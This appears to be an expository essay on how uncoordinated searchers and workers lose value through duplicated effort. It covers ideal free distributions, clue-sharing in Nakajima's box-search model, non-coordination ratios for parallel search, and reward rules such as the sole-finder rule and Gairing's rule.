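Ecologists reached the same equilibrium in a different way. Around 1970, Fretwell and Lucas asked how animals would spread over habitat patches of different quality. They assumed that animals know how good each patch is ("ideal") and can move wherever they like ("free"). The animals keep moving until none can gain by moving, so all occupied patches are equally good for the animals in them and no empty patch is better.

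Suppose 16 animals feed on two patches that supply 10 and 6 units of food a day. Ten animals settle on the first and six on the second, and each gets one unit. If one of the six moved to the first patch, it would get only 10/11 of a unit.

Collet and Korman show that when animals choose simultaneously and crowding never raises anyone's payoff, this distribution is the only symmetric equilibrium. According to *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution*, Cressman and Křivan proved that a strategy producing it is evolutionarily stable, so a few animals with a different strategy can't take over the population. Ecologists have tested whether animals distribute themselves this way.

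In the example, 62.5% of the animals are on the richer patch, in proportion to the food, whereas Ada and Ben each took the better item 87.5% of the time. If Ben took it only 62.5% of the time, Ada would expect about 6.9 from the 10 and 4.9 from the 6, so she would always take the 10. As the group grows, each person's chance of taking the 10 approaches 62.5%. With ten people, it would be about 63%, and they would almost always cover both items, losing less than 0.5% of the total on average. The ideal free distribution is therefore not wasteful in itself, but in coverage problems it becomes wasteful when there are few people per item.

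### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

In these examples everyone knows what the items are worth, but searchers usually have only clues, which may differ from person to person. Nakajima's model has sixteen boxes, one of which contains a prize, and eight searchers who each open one box at the same time. Each searcher gets a clue that names one box. The clue is right 20% of the time, and otherwise it names one of the fifteen wrong boxes at random. The group succeeds if anyone opens the right box. A box's value is the probability that it contains the prize, so the coverage value is the group's chance of success.

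| Rule | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that a given searcher is right | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens the best guess from the pooled clues | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Pooled clues, symmetric equilibrium under equal sharing | 2.7 | 0.344 | 0.599 |
| Everyone follows their own clue | 6.2 | 0.200 | 0.832 |
| Coordinator with the pooled clues | 8.0 | 0.107 | 0.859 |
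| No clues, independent random guesses | 6.5 | 0.063 | 0.403 |
| No clues, eight different boxes | 8.0 | 0.063 | 0.500 |

If everyone follows their own clue, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong. This happens with probability 0.8^8, or 0.168, which leaves a 0.832 chance of success.

The best guess from the pooled clues is the box that the most clues point to, with ties broken at random. It is right 38.3% of the time, nearly twice as often as a single clue. But if all eight searchers open that box, the group checks only one box.

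The coordinator sends one searcher to each box that at least one clue points to. Because some clues point to the same box, about two searchers are left over on average, and the coordinator sends them to boxes that no clue points to. This adds 2.7 percentage points to what people achieve by following their own clues.

The equilibrium figure of 0.599 is for a game in which all the searchers see all the clues and those who open the right box split the prize. Each clue that names a box makes it 3.75 times as likely to hold the prize, relative to the other boxes. If two clues name the same box and the other six each name a different one, the box with two clues has a 31% chance of holding the prize, each box with one clue 8%, and each of the rest 2%.

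In the symmetric equilibrium, each searcher opens the 31% box with probability 0.59 and each of the 8% boxes with probability 0.07. Nobody opens the other boxes, because a 2% box, even unshared, is worth less than a share of a better one. The group succeeds 52% of the time. If the searchers had followed their own clues, they would have opened all seven named boxes and succeeded 80% of the time.

The clues can also be more lopsided. If three of them name the same box and the other five each name a different one, the favourite has a 65% chance of being right and each of the others has less than 5%. An eighth of 65% is about 8%, which is still more than 5%, so all eight searchers open the favourite, as Ada and Ben both took the 10 when the alternative was worth 4. Nakajima calculates the equilibrium for every possible pattern of clues, and the average chance of success is 0.599. A coordinator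 with the same information does 1.43 times as well, which is below the limit of 1.875 for eight people.

### Why one answer can be worse than none

An organisation that collects everyone's clues and recommends one box to all of them does much worse than no organisation, and worse than eight people guessing at random. The limit of 1.875 doesn't apply here, because following the recommendation is not always an equilibrium. Searchers who split the prize would often gain by opening a different box.

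The chance of success falls even when only some searchers follow the recommendation. If one follows it and the other seven follow their own clues, the chance drops from 0.832 to 0.791. With four followers, it is 0.643. At least one clue already points to the recommended box, so followers add no new box to the search and may leave the box their own clue points to unopened.

The centre does worse because it gives only one answer. If it used the pooled clues to assign searchers to the best two boxes, the group would succeed 53% of the time, and 67% of the time with the best four. The centre would have to use seven boxes, for a success rate of 83.6%, to do better than eight people following their own clues.

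The loss depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the number of boxes grows, with half as many searchers as boxes, and a clue is always 3.75 times as likely to name the right box as any particular wrong one. The right box then attracts only a few clues, and some wrong box attracts more by luck. The chance that the single best guess is right falls towards zero, but if people follow their own clues, at least one of them still finds the right box about 85% of the time.

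If each clue is instead right 20% of the time regardless of the number of boxes, clues accumulate on the right box. In Nakajima's simulations, the best guess is then right about 95% of the time with 64 boxes and almost always with 256. An organisation with plenty of evidence can safely give everyone the same answer, although it would then be paying many people for work that one person could do.

### When shared information hurts, and when it helps

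Sharing clues can reduce discovery even if nobody recommends anything. Under equal sharing of the prize, following one's own clue is an equilibrium when clues are private. A searcher who does so expects about 0.104 of the prize, compared with 0.028 from opening any other box. When everyone sees all the clues, each searcher expects only 0.075 in the symmetric equilibrium. Sharing the clues therefore makes the group less likely to succeed and leaves every searcher worse off on average.

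Khovanskaya and Sonin (2007), in *Coordination, Duplication of Efforts, and the Role of Public Information in R&D*, found a similar effect with no private clues at all. Two researchers look for a treasure in a forest, which they treat as a line from 0 to 1, and each can search half of it. If the treasure is equally likely to be anywhere, any equilibrium has them search separate halves, and they always find it. Now suppose they both see a noisy signal that makes a spot at 0.8 twice as likely as a spot at 0.4. Sharing the best ground becomes more attractive than having poor ground to oneself. Both researchers search the stretch from a to 1, where a lies between 2/3 and 5/7, and neither searches the stretch from 0 to 1 − a. They miss the treasure with probability (1 − a)², so their chance of finding it falls from 100% to between 89% and 92%. (The paper gives this chance as 1 − a, which is actually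 the length of the stretch that nobody searches.)

This result depends on the two researchers being able to divide the forest perfectly when they have no signal. If they have no roles and each searches a random half, they find the treasure only 75% of the time, and the signal raises this to about 80% in the symmetric equilibrium. The signal therefore hurts researchers who could already split up and helps those who couldn't. The same is true in the sixteen boxes example, where pooled clues bring uncoordinated searchers to 60%, up from 40% if they would otherwise have guessed at random but down from 83% if they already had different clues to follow.

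Nakajima's later paper, *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?* (2026), gives an exact condition for when pooling clues helps. In the simplest version, some searchers pool their clues and all act on one best guess, while the others each follow their own clue. A searcher whose own clue is right half the time halves the group's chance of failure by following it. Adding them to the pool therefore helps only if their clue cuts the pool's chance of error by more than half.

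Whether pooling clues helps depends on the kind of clue. Suppose three searchers are looking for a prize in one of four boxes, and each would be right half the time alone. If each clue names a single box, the chance that at least one searcher finds the prize is 88% when everyone acts alone, 75% when two of them pool their clues, and 58% when all three do. If each clue instead lists two boxes, one of which certainly holds the prize, the chances are 88%, 92% and 94%. Pooling helps in this case because three such lists usually have only one box in common, and that box must hold the prize.

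Nakajima also checked 177 small cases with several kinds of clue. Pooling reduced the chance of success in 126 of them, raised it in 16 and made no difference in 35. Nakajima chose these cases to test the formula, so the counts don't show how often pooling helps in real organisations.

### Clues from a common source

People who follow their own clues do well in the sixteen-box model because their mistakes are independent. Real searchers often read the same papers and talk to the same experts. Nakajima models this overlap with a common source that is right 20% of the time, the same as any other clue. Each searcher copies it with probability c and otherwise gets an independent clue. Nobody knows who has copied.

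| Copying probability | Everyone opens the best guess | Symmetric equilibrium with pooled clues | Everyone follows their own clue | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.599 | 0.832 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.552 | 0.655 | 0.768 |
| 0.8 | 0.221 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.664 |
| 0.95 | 0.202 | 0.380 | 0.262 | 0.598 |

Copying hurts under every rule, but it does the most harm when people follow their own clues, because they increasingly open the same box without meaning to. If everyone copied, eight searchers would have a single clue between them and would succeed 20% of the time. In the equilibrium with pooled clues, some searchers still choose other boxes because they know that a crowd shrinks their share of the prize.

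The two rules have the same 43% chance of success when the copying probability is about 0.79. The eight clues are then worth about 2.7 independent ones on average. The coordinator's advantage over people who follow their own clues grows from 2.7 percentage points with no copying to 34 when the copying probability is 0.95.

These calculations assume that searchers know how common copying is and allow for it when they read the pooled clues. Counting clues without allowing for copying can mislead them. If the copying probability is 0.4, and six clues name one box and two name another, the box with two is more likely to hold the prize, because the six probably repeat one source and the two are more likely to be independent.

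The crossover at 0.79 is specific to these numbers. Nakajima repeated the calculation for 72 combinations, with 8 to 32 boxes, 4 to 8 searchers and clues that were right 10% to 30% of the time. When nobody copied, people who followed their own clues did better than the equilibrium with pooled clues in every combination. In 52 combinations, the pooled equilibrium overtook them at a copying probability between about 0.29 and 0.98. In the other 20, it was still behind at 0.98, the highest value tried. These were mostly cases with many boxes, few searchers and reliable clues. There is no general proof that the lead changes at most once, and the model leaves out differences in skill, the cost of searching, and the chance to try again.

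A smaller model in Nakajima's later paper suggests that the gain from sharing can be slight even when copying is common. Two searchers look for a prize in one of two places, and each has a clue that is right 60% of the time. If the clues are independent, sharing them lowers the chance of success in the symmetric equilibrium from 84% to 72%. Sharing helps when the probability that both clues come from one source is above about 0.54 but below 1, though it never raises the chance of success by much more than one percentage point. If one searcher were assigned to each place, they would always find the prize without any clues.

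## Search over time without communication

If eight searchers may open only one box each, they lose the treasure when they all miss it, but if they can keep opening boxes, two of them opening the same box only delays the search. Suppose k searchers look for one treasure, and each opens one box per step until somebody finds it. They can't talk, so nobody knows which boxes the others have opened. They all want the treasure found quickly and don't care who finds it.

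The searchers' loss should be measured by comparing the coordinator's result with that of the best rule everyone can follow without being assigned a role. This loss is not a price of anarchy, because the searchers share a goal. Unlike Ada and Ben with the items worth 10 and 4, they would keep an agreement to split up, but they have no way of making one.

### A range that widens over time

In 2016 the computer scientists Pierre Fraigniaud, Amos Korman and Yoav Rodeh solved a version in which an adversary hides the treasure in one of a line of boxes, ordered from most to least important. A lone searcher opens the boxes in order and reaches box x at step x. A coordinator assigns the boxes to k searchers in rotation, so that with three searchers the first gets boxes 1, 4, 7 and so on. The group then reaches box x at about step x/k, k times as fast as one searcher.

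Searchers without roles must all follow the same rule. If the rule leaves nothing to chance, they open the same boxes in the same order and are no faster than one person. The three computer scientists therefore had them randomise, in phases:

1. In phase 1, each searcher opens two boxes picked at random from the first k + 1.
2. In phase 2, each opens two more, picked from the boxes they have not yet opened among the first 2(k + 1).
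3. In phase i, each opens two from the boxes they have not yet opened among the first i(k + 1), and this continues until somebody finds the treasure.

The range widens by (k + 1)/2 boxes per step on average. To see why this is the right speed, suppose it widened by r boxes per step instead. At r = 1 the range never holds more than one box that any given searcher hasn't opened, so everyone opens the same box at each step. At r = k the range widens as fast as a coordinated group would advance, but the searchers open some of the same boxes and miss others, and they are soon spread over too many boxes to open the missed ones quickly.

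Box x enters the range at step x/r. At a later step t, each searcher has about (r − 1)t unopened boxes in range, so it opens box x with probability 1/((r − 1)t). The chance that all k searchers have missed the box by step t is about (x/(rt))^(k/(r−1)). Summing this over time gives an average of kx/(r(k + 1 − r)) steps to find the box, so the group is r(k + 1 − r)/k times as fast as one searcher. This speedup is 1 at r = 1 and r = k, and highest at r = (k + 1)/2.

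The speed-up at the halfway point is (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², and Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh proved that no rule without coordination does better. A coordinator achieves a speed-up of k, so a group without assigned roles can keep at most (1/4)(1 + 1/k)² of the ideal speed-up. This fraction is the non-coordination ratio.

| Searchers | Speed-up with a coordinator | Speed-up without | Non-coordination ratio |
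|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.03 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 0.26 |

If a treasure is in box 900, one searcher opening boxes in order needs 900 steps. Two searchers with a coordinator need 450, but two who can't communicate need about 800, which is 9/8 the speed of one searcher. As the group grows, its speed without communication approaches one quarter of its speed with a coordinator. In a large group of k searchers, the searchers start considering box x at about step 2x/k, twice as late as a coordinated group would reach it, and they take another 2x/k steps on average to find the treasure there.

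The ratio applies to distant boxes. If it included nearby ones, an adversary could always limit the speed-up to 1 by hiding the treasure in box 1, which nobody can open before step 1.

### When some boxes are likelier than others

Usually nobody is hiding the treasure on purpose, and searchers have some idea of where it is likely to be. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, sort the boxes from most to least likely and have the searchers follow the same algorithm. If a coordinated group needs T steps on average, the searchers need at most

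10 + 4(1 − 1/(k + 1))² T.

(The abstract misprints the factor as 4(1 + 1/k)².) The searchers need to know only how the boxes rank by likelihood, not each box's probability. The extra ten steps make this bound weak for short searches. If a large group could finish in 3 steps with a coordinator, the bound without one is 22 steps.

Searchers who know the exact likelihoods can do better. The group misses a box only if all k searchers miss it. By step t, each searcher has opened at most t boxes, so that searcher's chances of having opened each box add up to at most t. The best strategy divides this total among the boxes to minimize the chance that the group has missed the treasure. Korman and Rodeh found a single rule that does this at every step. It makes a searcher's chance of not yet having opened a box of likelihood p proportional to p^(−1/(k−1)), except that the least likely boxes are left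 unopened until later steps.

Two searchers look for a treasure that is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each searcher starts with the first box 60% of the time and otherwise with the second. At the next step, each opens the third box with probability 5/11, and otherwise opens whichever of the first two they haven't tried. They find the treasure in 1.46 steps on average. One searcher would need 1.67 steps, and two with a coordinator would need 1.17.

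In a large group the exponent is close to zero, so the rule treats boxes almost equally. With eleven searchers, if one box is half as likely as another to contain the target, each searcher is only 7% more likely to miss the less likely box than the likelier one, once both are being searched.

If M boxes are equally likely to hold the target, the best rule without communication is for each of the k searchers to open them in random order. The group then takes about M/(k + 1) steps on average to find the target, compared with M/(2k) under a coordinator, so it takes nearly twice as long when k is large. With 1,000 boxes and ten searchers, the averages are about 91 steps without a coordinator and 50 with one.

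Korman and Rodeh also analyzed Pareto distributions, in which the likelihood of box x is proportional to 1/x^b, with b between 0 and 1. At b = 1/2, box 100 is a tenth as likely as box 1. The searchers again pick at random from a widening range, which widens faster when the likelihoods are more even. With ten searchers, the range should grow by 19 boxes per step at b = 1/2, but by only about 10 when b is close to 1. Large groups take about 2 + b times as long as they would with a coordinator.

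| Time without a coordinator ÷ time with one (many boxes) | 2 searchers | 10 searchers | 100 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely boxes | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Pareto, b = 1/2 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| Pareto, b close to 1 | 1.67 | 2.64 | 2.96 |
| Guarantee for any likelihoods, ignoring the ten steps | 1.78 | 3.31 | 3.92 |

An earlier paper, *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016), seems to contradict the first row. It also assumes equally likely boxes, but finds that large groups take three times as long as they would with a coordinator, rather than twice as long. The results differ because the paper divides the group's time for each box by the time a lone searcher would take to reach it, then averages these ratios. A delay of 10 steps at box 10 therefore counts as much as a delay of 1,000 steps at box 1,000. This gives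 box x a weight of 1/x, as a Pareto distribution with b = 1 would, so the answer matches the third row. The factor of 2 is the right one for the expected length of the search.

### Lost time and lost chances

The factor of up to 4 measures lost time, while the 1.58 for a large group choosing once among equally good items measures value lost to collisions. The 1.58 also applies when searchers have a deadline. *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) shows that, whatever the likelihoods and the number of steps allowed, a coordinator's chance of finding the treasure in time is at most 1/(1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) times that of k searchers using the best common rule. This ratio is 1.54 for ten searchers and approaches 1.58 as the group grows.

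If a treasure is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes, ten coordinated searchers can open every box in 100 steps. Without coordination, each searcher has opened a tenth of the boxes by then, and the chance that at least one has found the treasure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The other 35% of the time, they must keep searching, mostly in boxes that someone else has already opened. The lack of coordination therefore matters more when finding the treasure late is nearly as bad as not finding it.

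### What the searchers get in return

Under the coordinator's plan, if one of the ten searchers drops out unnoticed, nobody opens that searcher's boxes, and there is a 10% chance that the group never finds the treasure. If the searchers open boxes in random order instead, losing one raises the average search time from 91 steps to about 100. If up to f searchers may drop out, Korman and Rodeh advise a group of k to use the rule meant for k − f searchers. Any extra survivors can only speed up the search.

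Planning for fewer searchers than expected matters a good deal when the range widens without end. Suppose 100 searchers use the best range for 100, but only 50 of them ever start. The range then widens too fast for them, and they find a distant treasure half as fast as a single person would. If they had planned for 50, they would be 13 times as fast as one person with 50 taking part, and 19 times as fast with all 100. Planning for 100 would make them 25.5 times as fast if all 100 took part.

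Comparing randomising with a coordinator who ignores dropouts is also a little unfair, because the coordinator could tell everyone to go on to the next searcher's list after finishing their own. With 1,000 boxes, ten searchers and one dropout, the group would then need about 60 steps, far fewer than the 100 needed with random order. Random order is faster only in bad cases, such as when five searchers with consecutive lists drop out. The backup plan then takes about 200 steps and random order about 167.

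Differing lists are a more serious problem for the coordinator, because everyone has to number the boxes in the same way. Suppose Ada is to open the odd-numbered boxes and Ben the even-numbered ones, but box 1 is missing from Ben's list. His second box is then really box 3, his fourth is box 5, and so on, so neither of them ever opens an even-numbered box. If they had picked from a widening range instead, the missing box would hardly matter. With that method, even if searchers rank a box quite differently, the group finds it on average no later than if everyone had ranked it as low as the searcher who ranked it lowest.

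These comparisons also leave out the time and effort that coordination takes. In the example where coordination cuts the search from 91 steps to 50, it saves each searcher the time needed to open 41 boxes, so it isn't worthwhile if agreeing on a plan takes longer than that. Ten people dividing up a list once would probably need much less time. Korman and Rodeh mention BOINC, a volunteer computing platform whose central server distributes work to hundreds of thousands of computers. Running a server takes few resources compared with all that computing, so such projects have reason to coordinate, though they have to cope with volunteers who disappear.

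### Rivals, and searchers who share a record

Selfish searchers can't divide up the places to search, even if they can talk. *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures* (Fershtman and Rubinstein, 1997) studies two rivals racing to find a prize hidden in one of several boxes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely boxes and Ada and Ben agree to take 50 each. If Ben knows Ada's order, he can open each of her boxes one step before she does. He then loses only if the prize is in the first box she opens, so he wins 99% of the time. To prevent this, both must search unpredictably, and in equilibrium each is equally likely to open any given box at any given step.

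Two people with a shared goal would also search this way if they couldn't talk, and they would take 4/3 as long as with a coordinator. Rivalry doesn't lengthen the search, but it can waste money because rivals may hire too many helpers. If a helper costs 0.09 and the prize is worth 1, each rival hires five under Fershtman and Rubinstein's formula. Together they spend 0.90 on a prize that one helper would eventually have found for 0.09.

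When people choose repeatedly, selfish moves are also no longer guaranteed to end in a stable allocation, as they are with a single choice. Suppose Ada and Ben each open two of three equally likely boxes, one after the other, and each earns less for finding the treasure together than alone. If Ada plans to open box 1 and then box 2, Ben does best to open box 2 and then box 3. Ada would then rather open box 3 and then box 1, which gives Ben a reason to change, and so on. Korman and Rodeh show that no pair of fixed plans is stable, so every equilibrium involves random choice. Under equal sharing, even the worst equilibrium finds the treasure by the deadline at least half as often as the coordinator, the same factor of 2 as before. Rivals who take turns can't collide in the same step. *Search for a moving target in a competitive environment* (Duvocelle, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) shows that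 in equilibrium each of them always looks where the chance of finding the object immediately is highest, even when the object moves.

Searchers without a full plan can still save time if they can see which boxes the others have already opened. If ten searchers pick at random among 1,000 equally likely boxes and update a shared record after every step, they rarely open the same box at once, and they finish within about a step of the coordinator's 50. Without the record, they finish 41 steps later than the coordinator. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) argues that communication doesn't help in this type of search, because ruling out one candidate reveals nothing about the rest. That is true of the unopened boxes, but the argument leaves out the time people spend reopening old ones.

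The record works so well here because hundreds of boxes are equally good. When only one or two next steps look attractive, searchers can all pick the same one before anything appears in the record. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two software agents with shared notes that did this.

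## Reward rules that narrow the gap

A foundation that sets the prizes could reduce wasted effort without giving anyone orders. Ada and Ben both choose the item worth 10 and leave the one worth 4 untouched. Each earns 5, though neither adds anything to what the other would produce alone, and different prizes could change their choices. Paying people differently wouldn't help searchers who already share a goal, because they waste time when nobody has told them who goes where.

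### Paying only a sole finder

The most direct remedy is the sole-finder rule, under which a person earns an item's full value if no one else chooses it and nothing otherwise. If Ben takes the item worth 10, Ada earns 0 by joining him and 4 by taking the other item, so she takes the other one. The total is then 14, as much as a coordinator could get.

When every attempt succeeds, this rule pays people exactly their marginal contribution, so any move that benefits the mover raises the total value by the same amount. Nakajima proves that every equilibrium without lotteries is then optimal, provided that anyone may choose any item and there are at least as many items as people. If two people shared an item, some other item would be empty, and either of them could earn something by moving there. In equilibrium, then, everyone works alone. If an empty item were worth more than an occupied one,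 the person on the occupied item would switch. The group therefore ends up on the most valuable items, one person each. (With fewer items than people, the same reasoning shows that somebody works on every item.)

The rule needs a small change when attempts can fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. A coordinator would then put both Ada and Ben on the 10, for an expected total of 7.5. If people who shared an item always earned nothing, Ada and Ben would split up and produce an expected 7. The sponsor should instead pay a person the item's full value when only that person succeeds on it. If both work on the 10, Ada earns 10 when she succeeds and Ben fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected pay is 2.5, which again equals her marginal contribution. She would expect only 2 from the 4, so she stays on the 10, as the coordinator would want.

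### The best that people without roles can do

With items worth 10 and 6, the sole-finder rule doesn't settle who gets the 10, so if Ada and Ben are identical and can't talk, they are back to a lottery. Suppose Ben takes the 10 with probability q. Ada earns 10(1 − q) on average from the 10 and 6q from the 6, and these are equal when q = 5/8. Under equal sharing it was 7/8. The expected total rises from 11.25 to

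10(1 − (3/8)²) + 6(1 − (5/8)²) = 12.25,

which is still well short of the coordinator's 16.

Other payments for a collision give other lotteries:

| What each person gets if both choose the same item | Chance that each takes the 10 | Expected total | Average pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full value | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Half the value (equal sharing) | 87.5% | 11.25 | 5.63 |
| A quarter of the value | 70.8% | 12.14 | 4.69 |
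| Nothing (sole-finder rule) | 62.5% | 12.25 | 3.75 |
| A fine of half the value | 54.2% | 12.14 | 1.88 |

A fine does worse than no pay, because it drives people away from the 10 too often. Collet and Korman prove that this pattern is general. Under the sole-finder rule, the symmetric equilibrium is always the best lottery that everyone could use, for any number of people and any values. No other rule of this type achieves that for all values. (The rules they compare pay a lone person the full value, and otherwise pay a fraction that depends only on how many people chose the item and never rises with that number.)

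Suppose k people each choose an item worth w with probability q, and a person is paid only if nobody else chooses the same item. Someone who chooses it earns w(1 − q)^(k − 1) on average, the value times the chance that everyone else stays away. Raising q slightly increases the expected total in proportion to the same quantity, since an extra visit adds value only when nobody else comes. In equilibrium every item in use pays the same on average, so shifting probability between them can't raise the total. Any other rule also pays or fines people for visits that add nothing, which moves the equilibrium probabilities away from the best ones for some sets of values.

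Ada and Ben need different roles to get from 12.25 to 16, and a queue is enough to provide them. If Ada chooses first and Ben sees her choice, she takes the 10 and he takes the 6. Under equal sharing, this works for these values but fails when the smaller item is worth 4, because Ben would get 5 by joining Ada on the 10. Under the sole-finder rule, it works for any values.

Rewarding people for their marginal contribution works less well when some of them can't see what the others are doing. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) studies groups in which k people have lost contact with the rest and assume that nobody else is there, while everyone else earns their marginal contribution. The worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the total achieved grows from 2 to k + 1. Suppose eleven people can all work on an item worth 1, and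 ten of them, all out of contact, each have a private alternative worth slightly less. Each of the ten assumes they are alone, so all eleven choose the common item, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 11.

In such cases, if the private items were worth slightly more than the common one, the ten would choose them and the outcome would be ideal. Seaton and Brown show that when the ratio is very bad, small increases in the items' values can always create an optimal equilibrium. In one of their simulations, the average total rose from 9% of the optimum to 46% when people sometimes chose at random instead of always following their rewards.

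### When people can reach only some items

An equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when people have different lists of items to choose from, as specialists do. Suppose items A and B are each worth 1. Ada can work on either, and Ben can work on A or do nothing. If Ada takes A, Ben earns nothing by joining her, so he may as well do nothing. Ada would earn the same on B, so she has no reason to switch. The total is 1, while a coordinator would get 2 by sending Ada to B and Ben to A.

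The example doesn't depend on ties. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 9, and Ben also has a third item, C, worth 1. If Ada works on A and Ben works on C, either would lose by moving, and the total is 11 instead of 19. Paying both of them the group's total value wouldn't help, since neither can raise the total by moving alone.

Equal sharing solves this problem. Ben joins Ada on A, because half of 10 is better than 1. Her reward drops to 5, so she leaves for B, where she gets 9. The sole-finder rule gives a newcomer nothing, so it protects whoever is already on an item, even somebody with a good alternative. Vetta's bound of 2 still limits the loss under the sole-finder rule, and Korman and Rodeh extend the bound to searches that last several rounds.

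### Gairing's rule

Equal sharing does badly when many people choose the same item, and the sole-finder rule does badly when one person blocks another. Gairing looked for the best compromise among rules that depend only on how many people choose an item. Under his rule, a lone person earns the item's full value, two people earn 41.8% each, three earn 25.4% each, four earn 18.0% each and five earn 13.9% each. Five people together get 69% of the value, and the sponsor keeps the rest.

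These odd numbers come from a variation on the earlier proof for equal sharing. Let f(j) be the fraction of an item's value that each of j people earns. In an equilibrium, people earn at least as much in total as they would by each moving alone to their place in the coordinator's plan. A person who moved to an empty item would earn its full value, and one who moved to an item with j people on it would earn the fraction f(j + 1). Comparing the two totals item by item shows that each unit of value on an item with j people can account for at most

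j·f(j) + 1 − f(j + 1)

units in the coordinator's plan. The price of anarchy is at most the largest of these numbers:

| People on the item | Equal sharing | Sole-finder rule | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Gairing chose the fractions so that every row gives e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Any lower target would force the fractions to start rising again as the crowd grew, and too many people would then choose the same task. For groups of two, the best second fraction is one half, so equal sharing is already the best rule of this type.

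No rule that looks only at the number of people on each item can guarantee more. Gairing's proof uses a family of examples, one of which has 49 people and 49 items worth 1 each. The items form a tree with levels of 1, 3, 9, 18 and 18 items, and each item below the top hangs from one on the level above. Ada can work only on the top item. Each of the other 48 people can choose between one of the lower items and the item it hangs from. Suppose they all take the upper of their two items. From the top level to the bottom, the items then have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 people each. Each item has one person fewer than the item it hangs from, so anyone who moved down would share with as many people as before. Their reward would not change, whatever the fractions are. This is therefore an equilibrium under every such rule, and it covers 31 items. If everyone except Ada took their lower item, the group would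 cover all 49, which is 1.58 times as many.

Self-interested people under Gairing's rule have the same worst-case guarantee as a coordinator limited to fast methods. In the earlier example of four people, one item worth 4 and four items worth 1, the rule moves one person off the big item, because the reward for each of four people working on it falls to 0.72. The other three stay and earn 1.02 each. The total is 5, compared with 4 in the worst case under equal sharing. The sole-finder rule would reach the maximum of 7.

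### A better worst case spoils the best case

Gairing's rule doesn't help Ada and Ben when the items are worth 10 and 4. The reward for joining the other person on the 10 is 4.18, still more than the 4 for choosing the other item alone, so both choose the 10 and lose 29% of the total value, as they did under equal sharing. Under the sole-finder rule, they would choose different items and get the full 14.

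*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) shows that no rule that rewards people for sharing an item can rule out this kind of loss. Suppose j people are on an item worth 1, each receives f(j), and each has a separate alternative worth slightly less than that. Nobody leaves, but a coordinator would move all but one of them and achieve a total nearly 1 + (j − 1)·f(j) times as large. There may be no better equilibrium. The paper proves that the largest value of this ratio over all j is the price of stability, which equals 1 only for the sole-finder rule. For Gairing's rule it is 1.42 with two people and rises towards 1.58 as the number of people grows, the same figure as for the worst equilibrium.

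In between, a designer has to choose. These are the best combinations for large groups, according to the formula that Ramaswamy and colleagues derive:

| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Best possible guarantee for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 |

The last small improvement in the worst case requires a large sacrifice elsewhere. Unless a designer has strong reasons to expect the worst equilibrium, a rule with a worst-case ratio of 1.6 looks better than Gairing's optimum.

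A reward rule can provide both guarantees if people learn one more fact. Ramaswamy and colleagues have each person compare the best item on their own list that nobody else is using with the best unused item that could come into use if they pushed somebody out, who might push out somebody else in turn. If the second item is worth more, Gairing's fractions apply to that person. Otherwise the sole-finder rule applies.

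In the example with A, B and C, Ben is on C, worth 1, but if he pushed Ada off A, she could take B, worth 9. Gairing's fractions therefore apply to Ben, and he joins Ada on A for 4.18. Ada can reach B, so the sole-finder rule applies to her, and she moves there. The total is 19. In the example with items worth 10 and 4, both people can reach everything, so the sole-finder rule applies to both and they split up. Under this combined rule, the best possible total is never more than 1.58 times the total at the worst equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium always achieves the best possible total.

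Ramaswamy and colleagues call the extra fact easy to obtain. That seems right for the sort of system they have in mind, a fleet of drones that already exchange messages. Among laboratories, somebody would have to track which projects are free and who could switch to what, and update the record whenever anyone moved, which is a large part of a coordinator's job.

*Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games* (2021) describes a similar trade-off between the value of the worst equilibrium and the value reached after each person has chosen once. A scientist who picks a project every few years may care more about the first round than about where everyone would eventually settle.

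### Computing the loss for any rule

Gairing's argument depends on cleverly chosen examples. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, replace much of the need for such examples with a standard computation. They sort items into types by how many people are on the item only in the equilibrium, only in the coordinator's plan, and in both. A group of n people allows only a limited number of types, so for this purpose any game reduces to a list of the total value of the items of each type.

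The totals for the equilibrium and the plan are weighted sums of these amounts. So is the difference between what people earn and what they would earn by moving to their places in the plan. This difference can't be negative in an equilibrium. A computer can therefore fix the equilibrium's total at 1 and find the largest total for the plan that meets this condition. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Paccagnan and Marden prove that the answer is the rule's exact price of anarchy, because some real game always attains it.

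With two people and equal sharing, the ratio can be worked out by hand. If Ada holds an item worth 1 in the equilibrium and Ben holds it in the plan, Ada earns 1 in the equilibrium and Ben would earn 1/2 by joining her. The difference of 1/2 lets the plan include items worth up to 1/2 in total that are empty in the equilibrium and that nobody would gain by switching to. The plan's total can then reach 1.5. No other type of item allows more, so the ratio is 1.5, which matches the bound of 2 − 1/n for n = 2.

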